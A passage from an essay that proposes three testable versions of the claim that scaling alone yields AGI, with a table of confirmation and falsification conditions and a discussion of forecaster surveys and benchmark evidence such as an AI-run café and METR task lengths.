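Real businesses are the messiest tests. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm where the company Andon Labs put an AI system in charge. It arranged the electricity and managed two baristas, but also ordered 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Most new cafés run by people fail too, so this is an anecdote rather than a measurement, and stronger models have come out since.

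Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even a near-perfect score on GDPval or the Remote Labor Index would not show that AI could do a whole job, because both use fairly self-contained tasks. No one knows whether the gap between AI's performance on clean and messy work is closing, because the two kinds of test have no common scale. Paired tasks might provide one. Examiners could set the same accounting job twice, once with a tidy brief and once with only the firm's mailbox, and record when models first match accountants on each. If the delay between the two dates shrank from one pair of tasks to the next, the different definitions of AGI would be converging.

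### Three versions to test

Because the abilities are so uneven, a useful version of the scaling claim has to specify a target. The three versions below differ in both target and recipe. All have a deadline at the end of 2035, and an independent panel tests the systems without knowing which is which.

The larger-GPT-3 version of the claim is that a model built with the 2020 recipe, changed only in size, will match a well-educated adult on cognitive tasks. The recipe is a transformer that only learns to predict text, with no reinforcement learning, long reasoning or tools. However large it was, such a model could not see, hear or carry memories from one session to the next. To keep the test fair, the target leaves these abilities out and requires full marks on the rest of Hendrycks's ten. The compute limit is 10²⁸ operations.

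The any-compute version allows pretraining, reinforcement learning, compute at answering time and teams of agents, but no new fundamental idea. In practice, it allows only methods on a public list that the panel draws up at the start of 2027. Training is limited to 10²⁹ operations. The resulting system must beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel cannot test every occupation, but it can draw 60 at random. If the system fell short in 5 percent of occupations, the sample would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time.

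The self-invention version has the same target but lets the models supply the missing ideas. A model that falls short can use up to 10²⁹ operations in total to run experiments and train a successor, without human help.

| Version | Confirmed if | Falsified if, by the end of 2035 | Dissolved if | Evidence in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger GPT-3 (no longer testable in practice) | A model within the limit gets full marks after smaller ones with the same recipe failed | Several careful runs at the limit fail | Judges agree on every change engineers made to keep training stable, but not on whether the recipe is still the same | Mostly against; undetermined, because nobody trains this way |
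| Any compute | A system within the limit passes using only listed methods | Systems using only listed methods reach the limit and fail | Judges agree on how the system works without each method, but not on whether one counts as a "fundamental" addition to the list | Undetermined; fast progress, but large gaps on messy work |
| Self-invention | A model working alone produces a successor that passes | Several attempts use the whole budget without success | Auditors agree on everything people did, but not on whether some of it counts as an "idea" | Undetermined; useful research help, weak invention |

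If nobody carries out the large runs, all three versions of the claim will remain undetermined. The version about a larger GPT-3 will almost certainly go untested, because developers now have better training methods. The closest evidence counts against it. GPT-4.5, a very large model without long reasoning, did far worse on the first ARC-AGI puzzles than the preview of o3, which reasoned at length. This result makes that version unlikely but does not refute it, since nobody knows what a much larger model would have scored.

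The any-compute version is the closest of the three to what people now argue about. Its supporters can cite Wiblin's recollection that in late 2025 many people in the industry believed AI could not do significant jobs without a major advance such as continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. Within two months, programmers were handing whole projects to AI agents, and Wiblin could find no progress on any of the supposed obstacles. In his view, more compute, data and reinforcement learning had again been enough. This is decent evidence that useful agents did not need those advances, but much weaker evidence about whether scaling can produce AI that does every job better than nine in ten professionals. On that question, critics can cite the café example in reply.

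The list of methods prevents some disputes, but not all. If a developer combined two listed methods and the judges agreed on how the system worked but not on whether the combination was new, their dispute would be verbal in Chalmers's sense.

Much of the evidence on self-invention comes from Anthropic. Wiblin reports that Claude was writing 80 percent of the company's merged code by mid-2026. AI systems judged that Claude Mythos suggested a better direction than the researchers' own in 64 percent of cases where the researchers thought they had gone wrong, and in 20 percent of cases where they thought they had chosen well. Even 20 percent could be valuable to a research team. But the researchers had already chosen the problems, and in Epoch AI's October test the models came nowhere near reinventing a recent training method. A good early sign would be success on ten such tests, each based on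 a method the model could not have read about.

The same events can also make the any-compute version false and the self-invention version true. This would happen if every system built with listed methods failed at the limit, but one of those systems invented a method that let its successor pass.

### What a panel of forecasters expects

The target in the last two versions is close to one that forecasters have already considered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five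 times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Both groups gave a median probability of 80 percent that this will happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. The experts put a 25 percent chance on 2039 or earlier and a 75 percent chance on 2065 or earlier.

A forecaster with exactly these numbers gives AGI only a 40 percent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4), so 2050 is not the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. If the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065, the chance reaches 50 percent around 2057.

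The dates may well be too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks. In the 2026 survey, they expected AI to complete software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model.

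But even perfectly accurate dates would not show whether scaling is enough, because the survey question allows any method. Two forecasters with opposite views of the scaling claim could both answer 2050. One is sure that current methods will suffice but expects chips and electricity to be scarce for decades. The other thinks current methods will fail and that somebody will find a better idea in the 2040s.

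The panel also forecasts its own future opinion, since the question resolves when more than half of the panellists agree that AGI exists. A panellist might expect AGI in 2045 but not expect most of the panel to agree until five years later. The question also excludes a system that does everything required but costs six times as much as people, although such a system would be strong evidence about what scaling can do.

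An exact definition does not remove all the disagreement either. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. A second forecast from the institute's panel, limited to methods already in use, would show how much of this disagreement is about scaling.
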